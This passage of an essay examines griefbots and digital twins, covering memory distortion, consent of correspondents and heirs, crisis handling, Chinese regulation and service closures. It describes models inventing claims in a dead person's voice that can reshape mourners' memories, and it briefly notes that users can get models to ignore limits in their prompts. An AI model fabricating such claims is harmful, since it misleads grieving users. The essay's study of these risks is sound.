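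Helena Ward, a philosopher at Oxford, calls the danger "mnemonic distortion". Ward's paper *Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion* appeared in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* in November 2026. As SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) reports it, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A griefbot makes new claims about the dead person, even if the user only wants to feel close to them. Someone who asks a simulated father about today's news will come away with a belief about what he would have thought.
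2. Some of these claims misrepresent the person.
3. True and false claims come in the same voice and style, with nothing to mark which is which. Ward calls this boundary conflation.
4. Users are badly placed to sort them. People tend to overestimate how accurate language models are and to trust a source that responds over one that doesn't, and grief can cloud their judgement.
5. Memory is reconstructive, meaning that people partly rebuild the past each time they recall it. A claim they have accepted can become part of what they remember.
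6. So some of what a mourner remembers about the dead person may come from the griefbot, and it may reshape or even replace what was there before.

Ward compares this to reading a biography of an author you know well. Much of it matches what you know, so you believe the rest, including some passages the biographer made up.

The first two steps are hard to dispute for any griefbot that generates text. They don't apply to a product like HereAfter, which played the person's own recordings and so was more like a photograph album.

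The Colorado interviews support the third step because participants judged authenticity by tone and word choice, which don't show whether a statement is true. Since fine-tuning copies a voice better than it stores facts, a model fine-tuned on a dead person's messages, without retrieval, could be the most convincing kind of griefbot and also one of the least accurate.

Some experimental evidence for the fifth step comes from a study unrelated to grief. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a video of a crime and then asked them questions about it, five of which were misleading. People questioned by a generative chatbot formed more than three times as many false memories as a control group, and 1.7 times as many as people who answered a survey. A week later, they had just as many false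 memories and were still more confident in them than the control group was.

The experiment shows that a chatbot can change what people remember, and that the change can last at least a week. But the researchers designed the questions to mislead, and the participants had seen the crime only once, on video. A granddaughter can check a strange claim against years of her own memories, though she would believe almost anything plausible about the many afternoons she has half forgotten. The experiment can't show which of these matters more.

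### The best reply to Ward

The most serious objection is that people have always remembered the dead in this way. University of Liverpool's *'Digital necromancy'* points out that mourners have long imagined what the dead would say about their troubles and successes, with photographs and heirlooms to help. In Scientific American's *How Well Can We Remember Someone's Life after They Die?*, a memory scientist sees no reason to trust memories of a dead relative more than any others. Families also swap stories, some of which are wrong, and Telakivi argues that chatbots can be "quasi-social partners" in this kind of shared remembering. By this argument, the made-up story about the scarf is not a new kind of harm, because a brother could have made it up too.

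Ward accepts much of this. According to SmarterArticles, Ward grants that people's memories of a dead parent can also shift when they imagine how the parent would have reacted, or when a sibling tells the story differently. Ward argues that griefbots carry a distinctive risk because the user didn't create the distortion and can't easily check it.

A brother's story may be just as hard to check as the model's, and he uses the same voice for what he saw and what he has embellished. The difference is that he may have been there, so on the whole his stories have some connection with what happened, and if pressed he can admit that he isn't sure. The model's story about the scarf had no such connection to that day, because it came from what people generally write about grandmothers and wind.

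The objection does expose a gap in the evidence, though. Neither interview study tried to compare how far memories of the dead drift with and without a griefbot, which would be needed to show that griefbots do special damage.

Ward also holds that the risk depends on design. One obvious remedy is for the griefbot to separate what the person wrote from the model's guesses. Retrieval makes this possible, and Kirchner's second IAN can already cite the note behind a claim. But the people in Colorado who called the archivist "grandpa" ignored a plain label on the whole conversation. They might pay more attention to labels on individual claims, but this has not been tested.

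### Comfort

Both groups of interviewees reported more comfort than harm. One young woman in the Fudan study had sometimes thought, while her grandmother was suffering, that her grandmother would be better off dead, and she felt guilty about it afterwards. When she talked to the griefbot, it felt as if her grandmother was forgiving her. "I know it is not real," she told Li and Lan, but she felt better.

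Her case shows that griefbots can comfort people without deceiving them, since she got relief without believing that her grandmother had spoken. But her relief probably depended on the chatbot being an inaccurate copy of her grandmother, because a chatbot with a few kind memories in its prompt would forgive almost anyone. If her grandmother had held grudges, a faithful griefbot might have refused to forgive her.

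Other users valued having somewhere to take their grief. When one told a friend how she felt about her grandfather's death, the friend answered that what was done was done and she had to move forward. Users could talk to a griefbot at any hour without worrying about wearing out a friend. The woman in the scarf story compared hers to a crutch that could support her for a moment.

Live Science's *AI griefbots could change how we mourn* describes how a woman called Roro made a chatbot of her dead mother and released it for others to use. She found it "incredibly healing" when a friend wrote to say that her mother would have been proud, so at least part of the healing came from a living person's response to the chatbot. She also wanted the chatbot to give other people the words they needed to hear, which is generous but different from giving them the words their mothers would have used.

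A griefbot might also help someone hold on to a relationship. *Digital Doppelgängers* imagines a teenage girl who loses her father and may in time forget how it felt to be guided by him. A simulation with his jokes and his way of giving advice could remind her of the values he taught her. But *Digital Doppelgängers, Human Relationships, and Practical Identity* also reports the philosopher Michael Cholbi's objection that photographs, videos and letters already do this and show more vividly who the person was. Cholbi adds that grief is selective, since mourners look for the aspects of a person that meet their emotional needs.

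One of the Fudan users, however, had only vague memories of her grandmother when she tried to recall them alone, and she felt that talking to the griefbot had deepened them. Her feeling is evidence that the griefbot helped her in a way that thinking alone did not, but not that the deeper memories were accurate, because an invented detail like the scarf can also be vivid.

People in both studies worried about dependence. One man in Colorado said he might not like the person he would become if he used such a griefbot for months. A woman feared for her brother, who months after a death was still asking how the dead woman could have done this to him. She thought he could become addicted to looking for an answer. In the Fudan study, a man was afraid of treating the griefbot as his dead friend and then being hurt a second time. These fears were about what might happen, and neither paper describes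 anyone who wanted to stop and couldn't. The Colorado participants mostly feared for other people.

### Which harms have people reported?

The most direct evidence is for users making a flattering copy of the person. They said they had left out shameful things and were letting themselves forget harsh ones. Their accounts don't show that they would have remembered those things longer without a griefbot.

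Nobody in these studies reported believing something bad about a dead relative that a griefbot had made up, but there are good reasons to take the possibility seriously. The scarf story shows that a model can invent a family scene that the user can't refute. A model could also invent something cruel about the family, much as Milano and Marocco's paranoid model invented disloyal friends. *Ethical dilemmas and the reconstruction of subjectivity in digital mourning* (2025) lists misrepresentation of a dead person's moral character among the risks of such systems, but as a concern raised by other scholars, not as a finding of its own.

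Mourners would probably reject a crude slander of the person they lost. A participant in *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* (2026) expected to find a griefbot ridiculous if it differed greatly from the person they remembered. An invented flaw is more dangerous when it fits something the mourner already half believes. The woman with the belittling father may have wondered since childhood whether he wanted her. She would be much more likely to believe the griefbot than a daughter who had never doubted that her father wanted her.

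Harm from accurately copied flaws has the least evidence, since neither study contains a clear case of someone hurt again by a copy of a dead person's cruelty. This is unsurprising, because people built these griefbots by writing descriptions, usually of someone they missed, and giving them to chatbots that developers had trained to be polite. Someone with a cruel parent may not have wanted a griefbot. None of this would protect a family that fine-tuned a model on forty years of a man's letters, including those he wrote when he was angry.

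### How researchers could measure the harm

Interviews are good for finding out what happened in a conversation and what it meant to someone, including details a questionnaire would miss. But they tend to detect comfort much better than false memories. People know when they feel comforted, but a false memory feels like any other memory, so the person doesn't know there is anything to report.

The questions can also bias users' answers in the opposite direction. The Fudan interview guide asked users whether the griefbot had "subtly influenced" their actual memories of the dead person. A thoughtful person who hears that question may well start to think it has.

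Grief scales let researchers compare scores across people and over time. In the widely used Inventory of Complicated Grief, people rate 19 items from 0 to 4, for a maximum score of 76. The items cover experiences such as longing for the dead person and being unable to accept the death. Neither interview study used such a scale. Scientific American reports that psychologists are generally cautious about broad claims for or against griefbots, and that few rigorous studies have been completed.

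A grief scale is of little use without a comparison group, because grief usually eases with time. Suppose the average score of griefbot users falls from 40 to 30 over six months. If the average for similar mourners without a griefbot fell from 40 to 24, the griefbot may have slowed recovery. If it fell only to 35, the griefbot may have helped. Researchers would also have to assign the griefbots at random. Otherwise the users might be people whose grief was already unusually severe, or who had nobody else to talk to.

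Even a well-run trial with a grief scale could miss the effect of a flattering copy. A woman who comes to remember her stern father as gentle may well grieve less, and the trial would count that as a success. To detect the change in her memory, researchers would need to ask her to describe him, faults included, before she first used the griefbot and again six months later. They could ask her brother to do the same. If they also kept every conversation, they could check whether a new memory had first appeared in one of the griefbot's replies. A comparison group could spend the same time with photographs and letters, which would also test Cholbi's objection.

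Short studies of volunteers leave out many of the people most likely to be harmed. Manning and colleagues accepted only people willing to talk to an AI version of the person they had lost, and asked about their emotional readiness before starting. The researcher who relayed the AI's replies was there partly to stop harmful ones. These were proper precautions with grieving people, but they also made the study less likely to find harm. A single session also can't reveal dependence, which takes time to develop.

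The Fudan users had much more experience, but Li and Lan found them on social media platforms where people discuss digital mourning, and included only those who had used a griefbot for at least a month. This excluded anyone so upset by a griefbot that they deleted it in the first week. The paper describes memory changing in stages, from stronger recollection to idealisation to blurring, based on interviews of about an hour at most in which people looked back over months of use. The researchers did not follow anyone from one stage to the next.

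Flaws that a model accurately copies from a person are the hardest to study, because no ethics committee should let researchers give a grieving daughter a griefbot built to belittle her. Researchers could instead follow families who have already fine-tuned a model on a relative's papers. They could also start with a model of a living person. Relatives could talk to the model, see how its harshness affected them, and then ask the person whether they would really have said that.

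## Consent, oversight and who decides which flaws stay

Someone who hands over ten years of email to make a digital twin knows roughly what the emails contain, but not what other people could learn from the twin. The biased manager never put his distrust of provincial universities into words, but anyone with access to a faithful twin of him could expose it by submitting two applications that differ only in the university. Consent to imitation therefore has to cover traits the person never chose to disclose and may not know about.

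### What the source person agrees to

Ines, the invented novelist who catastrophises, might agree to a twin that discusses her novels with readers. A reader could then give it a depression questionnaire or ask what it really thinks of her sister. The answer could reveal something Ines had kept to herself, or it could be made up and attribute a false confession to her, and the reader couldn't tell which. Ines might accept some exposure and still object to false confessions.

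The study of five older adults left it unclear whether a twin reveals its source person's cognitive score. If a stricter test shows that it does, putting a twin of an ageing parent online could amount to publishing part of their medical record.

A useful consent form would name the audience, the permitted subjects, an end date and how the system will be built, because the method determines what can be removed if consent is withdrawn. Ines can delete one letter from a search index or discard a whole LoRA add-on, but removing one letter's influence from the add-on requires retraining it without that letter.

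She could also try the twin before anyone else does. Annoni and colleagues suggest that a convincing likeness would ideally pass a test of self-recognition, in which the person reads its outputs and is willing to endorse them. That would be a sensible last step before release, but it won't catch blind spots, since the manager would endorse his twin's biased rejections. An independent tester would catch more blind spots. The tester might also learn something the manager didn't know about himself, such as an early sign of illness, so the manager should decide beforehand whether he wants the results and who else may see them.

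Some people will never be asked to consent to a model of themselves. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that their twin needed no training or special hardware, only a text archive, a personality test and a written self-description. The target supplied the test and the self-description, but a former partner with years of messages already has an archive and could write rough versions of the other two from memory. The researchers suggest a procedure modelled on American copyright takedowns, in which people could file "identity infringement" claims against unauthorised clones. That could work against a website, but it would do little about a twin on the former partner's own laptop, which the target may never hear of.

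### The people on the other side of the conversation

Much of a twin's material can belong to other people. The archive behind the Personal Imitation Game held 434,085 messages from 4,637 conversations between 2013 and 2024. The lead author had sent 38.9 percent of them, and other people had written the remaining 265,000 or so. He had talked to 2,949 people, who had not explicitly agreed to the use of their messages. Half of the conversations had five messages or fewer, so many of these people barely knew him.

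Even 2,949 is an undercount, because it leaves out people who were discussed but took no part in the conversations. If Ines complains to her sister about her editor, the count leaves out the editor, even though the editor is the one the twin may insult.

Wellyanto and colleagues worked under a university ethics board and took more care than most builders would, but their safeguards still left gaps.

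| Safeguard | What it prevented | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Only the lead author read other people's messages, and the raw files stayed on his device | Colleagues reading his friends' secrets | The processed messages still went to his private account with Google's cloud service |
| He replaced names with codes and deleted the key | The twin naming a friend | A friend's story can identify them without a name |
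| He took out sensitive conversations by hand | The worst disclosures | He decided what was sensitive, not the people concerned |
| The twin used retrieval, with no training | Private messages shaping a model's weights | Passages from both sides of a chat still went into the prompt |
| A facilitator watched each session and could stop it | Leaks during a game (none occurred) | Few commercial services could afford this |
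| The team destroyed the processed archive and the index at the end | Later reuse | Nobody can test the same twin again |

Deleting the key that links names to codes protects friends from exposure but makes it harder to honour a later refusal. If a friend had asked the author to take her out, he could not have looked up her code and would have had to reprocess the raw messages. Removing names may also prevent the twin from recalling something useful, because the passages no longer show whom they concern.

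Two of the six platforms, Tinder and Hinge, export only the messages the user sent, so the archive never included the words of the author's matches. Other platforms could do the same. A twin would then be trained on answers without the questions, which would make it worse at recognizing when its source person was joking. The answers could still reveal a secret, for example if one began "so sorry about the diagnosis".

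In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages. According to Wellyanto and colleagues, the criticism centred on the other party in each conversation, who gets no notice and can't opt out. They explain the objection using contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea that information stays subject to the norms of the setting where people shared it. A friend who confides in a private chat hasn't thereby agreed to let those words move to a company with its own rules on storage, training and legal access.

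The researchers want messaging platforms to handle consent, because a platform can notify the other person, respect a refusal for one conversation and withdraw access later. But the ChatGPT plugin reads a copy of the archive stored on the user's computer, which the platform doesn't control. The researchers also leave open whether access should require explicit consent or only the absence of a refusal. Requiring explicit consent would exclude much of a decade-old archive, because people change their numbers, lose touch and die. But if silence counted as consent, friends who had died would be included even though they could not refuse.

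Until platforms offer such controls, a careful builder could use the source person's own messages, add other people's only with their consent, and leave out conversations that were mainly about someone else's troubles. The resulting twin would be less accurate, probably most of all about how the source person behaves in a crisis, since friends are most likely to withhold those conversations.

### What heirs may do with the papers

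Xue Hanlin, a graduate student in AI at Peking University, lost his father to a heart attack in 2021. 黄 (2026), in *AI“复活”父亲后，一对东亚父子的赛博和解*, describes how Xue built an agent to imitate his father one night in March 2026. It took just over three hours, nearly two of them spent getting his chat history out of WeChat. He had about 3,000 messages with his father. Afterwards he didn't talk to the agent for more than three months, although strangers who saw his video about it offered him tens of thousands of yuan to recreate their own relatives. He later got his father's phone from his mother, hoping that more data would make the imitation more complete.

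His father chose to send him each of those 3,000 messages. The phone may also hold what he told his wife, colleagues and friends, so a more complete model of him may include sides he kept from his son. The father died eighteen months before ChatGPT came out, so he is unlikely to have left instructions about this, and inheriting his phone doesn't establish what he would have allowed.

In *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*, Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024) distinguish three roles. Data donors are the people whose words go into the model, data recipients hold those words after the donor dies, and interactants talk to the result. Xue was both a recipient and an interactant, and he also built the agent. Nobody in the project was responsible for representing the donor. In *Generative Ghosts*, Meredith Ringel Morris and Jed Brubaker (2024) distinguish ghosts that people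 make of themselves from ghosts that others make of them. People who make their own could at least choose which flaws to keep, though they would probably keep the ones they like.

Heirs may also disagree. The woman whose father belittled her work might want his contempt taken out of a griefbot, while her brother insists that without it the bot isn't their father. Neither has an obviously better claim. They could each build a griefbot from the letters they received, so that each bot would draw only on what their father chose to tell that child. The two bots might contradict each other, but their father may also have told his children different things.

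### What users agree to

Users can consent only if they know what they are talking to. After the games, the researchers asked the author's 20 friends whether any player might have been an AI, and 14 reported no suspicion. An ethics board had approved the deception, and the researchers told everyone the truth at the end of the session. An applicant who exchanges emails with the manager's AI twin would get no such explanation.

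People can also become users of a griefbot they never asked for. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska imagine a parent who secretly pays for a twenty-year subscription to a griefbot of himself to comfort his adult children. One child ignores it and gets a stream of messages in his voice. The other talks to it until she is exhausted, then finds that she can't suspend it because of the contract her father signed. The researchers conclude that both the person a griefbot imitates and the people who interact with it should have to consent.

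### The case for leaving the flaws in

A provider who softens a twin has to choose a standard to soften it towards. *Guardian Angels*, Branwen's proposal for a twin that shares its user's values, argues that the usual standard is the taste of an average rater who doesn't exist. Developers train chatbots on human ratings, but in one study he cites, raters disagreed on as many as 35 percent of simple comparisons between summaries. He complains that developers tend to treat such differences as noise. He also thinks the resulting character serves the company that owns it, because companies profit from advertising and subscriptions whether or not the user gains anything.

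If a griefbot's provider has quietly removed a dead man's harshness, his daughter can't know whether a kind reply reflects anything he felt, and every compliment becomes suspect, including those he would have meant.

But providers offer these systems to people who may be distressed and inclined to believe them. Annoni and colleagues worry about grieving families and people seeking psychological support who form attachments to "sophisticated illusions". A daughter can easily dismiss contempt from an ordinary chatbot, but the same sentence in her father's voice may confirm what she has feared since childhood. The company that sells her the service can hardly blame him for it.

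Both sides have a point, but they are partly arguing about different things. Branwen objects to changing the twin's character, while the worry about vulnerable users is about what the twin says to a particular person at a particular moment. A provider can sometimes limit what the twin says without changing its character.

### A living user's private twin

If Ines uses a model fine-tuned on her own writing to draft letters and plan novels, she should decide whether it stays gloomy. She knows how she writes, she can ignore the drafts, and a cheerful model would be useless for her books. A company that removed her pessimism from the model for her own good would be treating part of her work as a defect.

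Branwen, however, wants his twin to screen messages and deal with the outside world, and the people it deals with haven't agreed to its flaws. If the manager's twin sorts job applications, an applicant rejected out of prejudice is no better off because the manager shares that prejudice. The user's right to an unedited twin is therefore a much stronger reason to preserve flaws in its character than to let it act on them.

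Wellyanto and colleagues would limit those actions by giving a twin full autonomy only for low-stakes tasks and requiring human approval for things like financial commitments. They say a separate program has to check each action, because users and outsiders can get a model to ignore limits written in its prompt. This would stop a twin from signing a contract on its own, but it wouldn't prevent the biased rejections if the manager, who shares the bias, is the one approving them. His employer would need an outside check, such as regular tests with paired applications.

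The hands-off view is hardest to defend when Ines herself is in danger. During a bad month, she might ask her twin whether there is any point in finishing the book, and then whether there is any point in anything. A friend would notice the change of subject, but a twin that shares her outlook might agree with her, and she would have reason to take its agreement seriously because it thinks as she does.

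She could decide in advance, while she is well, what the twin should do. It might drop the imitation, give her the number of a crisis line and offer to message her sister. A rule she wrote respects her control over the twin better than a company's rule would. But this approach won't help people who never think they will need a rule. If someone runs a twin on their own computer, there may be nobody else to impose one. A company that sells twins to thousands of strangers can't know which users are at risk, so it has good reason to set a minimum for everyone and let users add to it.

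### A griefbot of someone who died by suicide

Daniel, also invented, died by suicide at 34. He left twelve years of messages, most of them funny and many short-tempered. In his last eight months he wrote mainly that he was a burden to everyone. His sister Leah wants to talk to him.

On the fidelity view, leaving out those eight months would misrepresent him. Leah may also be tired of hearing that he was fine. But if the builder includes those months, the griefbot may tell her in his voice, while she is grieving, that life isn't worth the trouble. The despair may also spread to unrelated conversations, since fine-tuning on depressed choices has changed how models talk more generally.

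Leah will probably ask the model why he did it. If he never wrote down his reasons, the model will make up an answer, which may blame her. Nobody could defend that answer as faithful to his writing, because his writing wouldn't include an explanation.

Making Daniel gentler might not make the griefbot safer, because a kind reply about death could do more harm than a gloomy one. A model that tries to comfort her could well say that he is at peace now and that nothing hurts any more. Someone in despair might hear that as a recommendation to die.

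A provider should therefore stop the griefbot from generating anything about Daniel's death, his reasons or his wish to die, whatever the tone, instead of blocking only the harmful answers. If the griefbot normally talked about his death but went silent when Leah asked whether he blamed her, she might take the silence as a yes. The refusal should come from the service, in plain words, because even a kind refusal in Daniel's voice would be another invention.

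Leah can still use a search tool to find the actual messages he wrote in those eight months, with their dates, and she can choose to read them with someone beside her. The provider also doesn't have to remove his temper or his bad jokes. It should follow any instructions he left about those. If he left none, his family can decide, within the limits of what he chose to tell them. The provider should be able to veto only what could seriously harm the person typing.

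### Rules on replicas of the living and the dead

China's interim measures on human-like AI services, which five government agencies issued and which took effect on 15 July 2026, address several of these points directly. シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation, shows that they cover services offered to the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating for continuing emotional interaction. A commercial griefbot fits that description well. Work assistants are exempt, so a twin that only drafts its owner's emails probably would be too. Xue's agent, which he built for himself, doesn't look like a service to the public.

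Article 8 bans content that encourages, glorifies or hints at suicide, along with verbal abuse that damages a user's dignity or mental health. It also bans pleasing users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. A flattering copy may therefore break the rules too, so a provider can't comply just by making every dead relative nice. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026) quotes a law school dean who expects companies to move away from maximising immersion and towards healthier limits. That shift is awkward for griefbot makers, because they sell a convincing likeness.

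The measures also give the state a say in which traits count as flaws. Training data must conform to "core socialist values", and a service may not produce what the authorities regard as subversion or "historical nihilism". A griefbot of a man who spent his life criticising the Communist Party would probably have to omit the opinions his family remembers best. Any law meant to keep harmful traits out of twins would require someone to decide which traits are harmful.

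Chinese providers may not offer virtual relatives to minors, so a bereaved fifteen-year-old can't legally get a griefbot of her father from them. Rahmat Lim's *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* describes an earlier draft that would also have barred services from simulating relatives for elderly users. The final text drops that ban and instead calls for providers to guide and warn elderly users, so a widow of eighty can still talk to a simulation of her husband. Legislators evidently reconsidered whether protecting elderly users required a ban.

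Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the highest fine at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), for violations that harm someone's life or health. That is small for a sizeable company, though the authorities can also order a provider to stop the service.

China's Supreme People's Court added guidelines on AI disputes in September 2026. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) reports that people may not create or distribute recognisable digital replicas of others, including cloned faces and voices, without their consent. A provider can be liable if it learns that its system has produced infringing content and doesn't act in time, as can a user who deliberately prompts a system to produce such content. 人民日报 (*People's Daily*) reports in *AI换脸拟声、AI复活逝者，最高法划红线了！* (2026) that the court names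 "AI revival" of the dead among the practices it is addressing and extends protection to dead people's personal interests.

These reports are mostly about faces and voices, and it isn't clear how a court would treat a twin that only writes. The manager's colleagues might recognise him from two lines written by his text twin. The gap is wider in China's draft rules on "digital virtual humans", which would forbid builders to model a specific person's likeness or voice without consent. Ma (2026), in *Analysis of China’s Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services*, quotes a definition that requires a virtual image "simulating human appearance", so a chatbot without an avatar would seem to fall outside it.

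The draft would otherwise give source people more control. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China closes consultation on draft Administrative Measures* reports that providers would need separate consent before using sensitive personal information to model someone, and would have to delete personal information when that consent ends. It doesn't settle whether deleting the letters would be enough if a fine-tuned model remained. The consultation closed on 6 May 2026. In August, *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用* (陈, 2026) still called for the government to bring the rules into effect.

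European data protection law leaves a different gap, because the General Data Protection Regulation doesn't apply to the personal data of dead people, though member states may make their own rules for them. It does protect living correspondents, except when someone uses their data for purely personal or household activity. Wellyanto and colleagues stress that this exemption places a person's handling of their own correspondence outside the regulation but doesn't amount to permission from anyone. They doubt that it would cover a research project, and a company selling griefbots would have an even weaker claim to it. The regulation also helped make their archive possible. To give people control of their own information, it requires platforms to let users download their data, which can include a good deal of other people's information.

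### Screening and testing before release

Screening a corpus for flaws is a separate job from screening it for secrets, where removing a friend's medical history, for example, protects the friend. Removing the source person's rages changes the portrait of that person, so whoever does it should keep a list of what they removed and let the family see it. Otherwise relatives may later treat the absence of rages as evidence about the person.

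Someone also has to read through the writing. The Personal Imitation Game reports that its lead author went back through exchanges with former partners and confidences from close friends, some of whom had since died, and it warns that users will need support with such work. An heir may come across an affair or a debt. A program running on the family's own computer could screen the writing first, but a person would have to check what it flags, since such filters can mistake victims of abuse for abusers.

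Before release, the provider should compare the twin with its starting model and with a matched person's twin, using both long conversations and single questions, to see which remedy could work. If the starting model breaks down as often as Ines's twin, the provider needs a different starting model. If only the twin of Tomas, the calm novelist, breaks down as often as hers, the training procedure is probably the cause. It makes sense to look at Ines's letters only if her twin breaks down more often than both. The provider should repeat the tests whenever the starting model changes.

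A griefbot that gets through 300 simulated crises without a harmful reply could still have a true failure rate of about 1 percent, because the upper limit (at 95 percent confidence) is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. The Chinese measures require a safety assessment before launch and again when a service reaches 100,000 monthly users. If one in a hundred of those users told the griefbot once a month that they wanted to die, a 1 percent failure rate would mean about ten harmful replies every month. A provider with that many users needs thousands of tests on this one situation, and people to review what happens after release.

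### Disclosure and crises

Chinese providers must tell users they are dealing with an AI, remind them after every two hours of continuous use, and show a more prominent notice to anyone who seems dependent. These general notices may not achieve much, because participants in the Colorado study called a griefbot "grandpa" just after it had introduced itself as a narrator. A notice attached to a particular claim would at least give the user new information, for instance that nothing in the dead man's papers mentions the subject.

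Marketing can undo the effect of any notice. Annoni and colleagues quote Eternos's promise that a person's "essence lives on in perpetuity". A more honest description would state which writing the provider used, whether that writing changed the model's weights, which model the provider started from and what it removed. Few mourners will read all of that, but a reporter or a regulator might.

When a user shows extreme distress, the Chinese measures require the service to produce calming content and encourage the person to seek help. If the user's life seems to be at risk, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or an emergency contact, whose details it may have collected at registration. This can fail with griefbots, because a widow may, out of habit, have listed the husband she is simulating as her emergency contact. Providers should ask for a living contact and check now and then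 that the details still work.

The measures don't specify whose voice should deliver the calming words. A plea in her husband's voice might move the widow more than a notice from a company. It would also strengthen her reliance on the griefbot at the worst time, and if the model then said the wrong thing, she would hear that in his voice too. No study in either group of griefbot interviews tested this. Until one does, it is safer for the service to drop the imitation and connect her with a person.

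### Closing a griefbot down

HereAfter announced in July 2026 that it was closing. 小金牙 (2026) reports in *用AI“复活”家人，似乎不是个好生意* that the company had sold a one-off plan for $199.99 and that customers now had to email it to get their recordings back. A competitor published a guide to recovering them that ended by inviting readers to try its own product. StoryFile filed for bankruptcy protection in 2024, and Eternos renamed itself Uare.ai and now targets living creators and professionals who want to sell their knowledge.

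HereAfter played real recordings, so its customers could at least recover the substance of what they had bought. A fine-tuned griefbot is harder to hand over. The company could give the family the LoRA add-on, but it works only with the starting model it was trained on, and the family may have no right or means to run that model. If the griefbot relies on prompts and retrieval, the company can hand over a readable archive and the instructions. The family could try these with another model, though the result might have a noticeably different temper. Providers should explain this before the sale and keep the original papers separate from anything the model generated.

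The Chinese measures require providers to give notice before a service stops, or to announce it promptly if that isn't possible, and to let users copy and delete their chat histories. They don't require a provider to keep the griefbot running or to pass it on. A grief counsellor quoted by 小金牙 says that losing access can feel like losing the person again. Researchers at Cambridge have called for a dignified way of retiring these services that considers the wishes of both the person simulated and the people who talk to the simulation.

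Some users will want to stop while the company still wants them to continue. One customer told 小金牙 that he was less inclined to renew and could slowly let go. The Chinese rules forbid a service to keep a user talking once they have asked to leave, which matters when a bot imitating their mother asks them to stay. Where several relatives share a griefbot, each should be able to leave without the others' agreement. Deleting it for everyone is a bigger step, and should follow the source person's end date if they set one.
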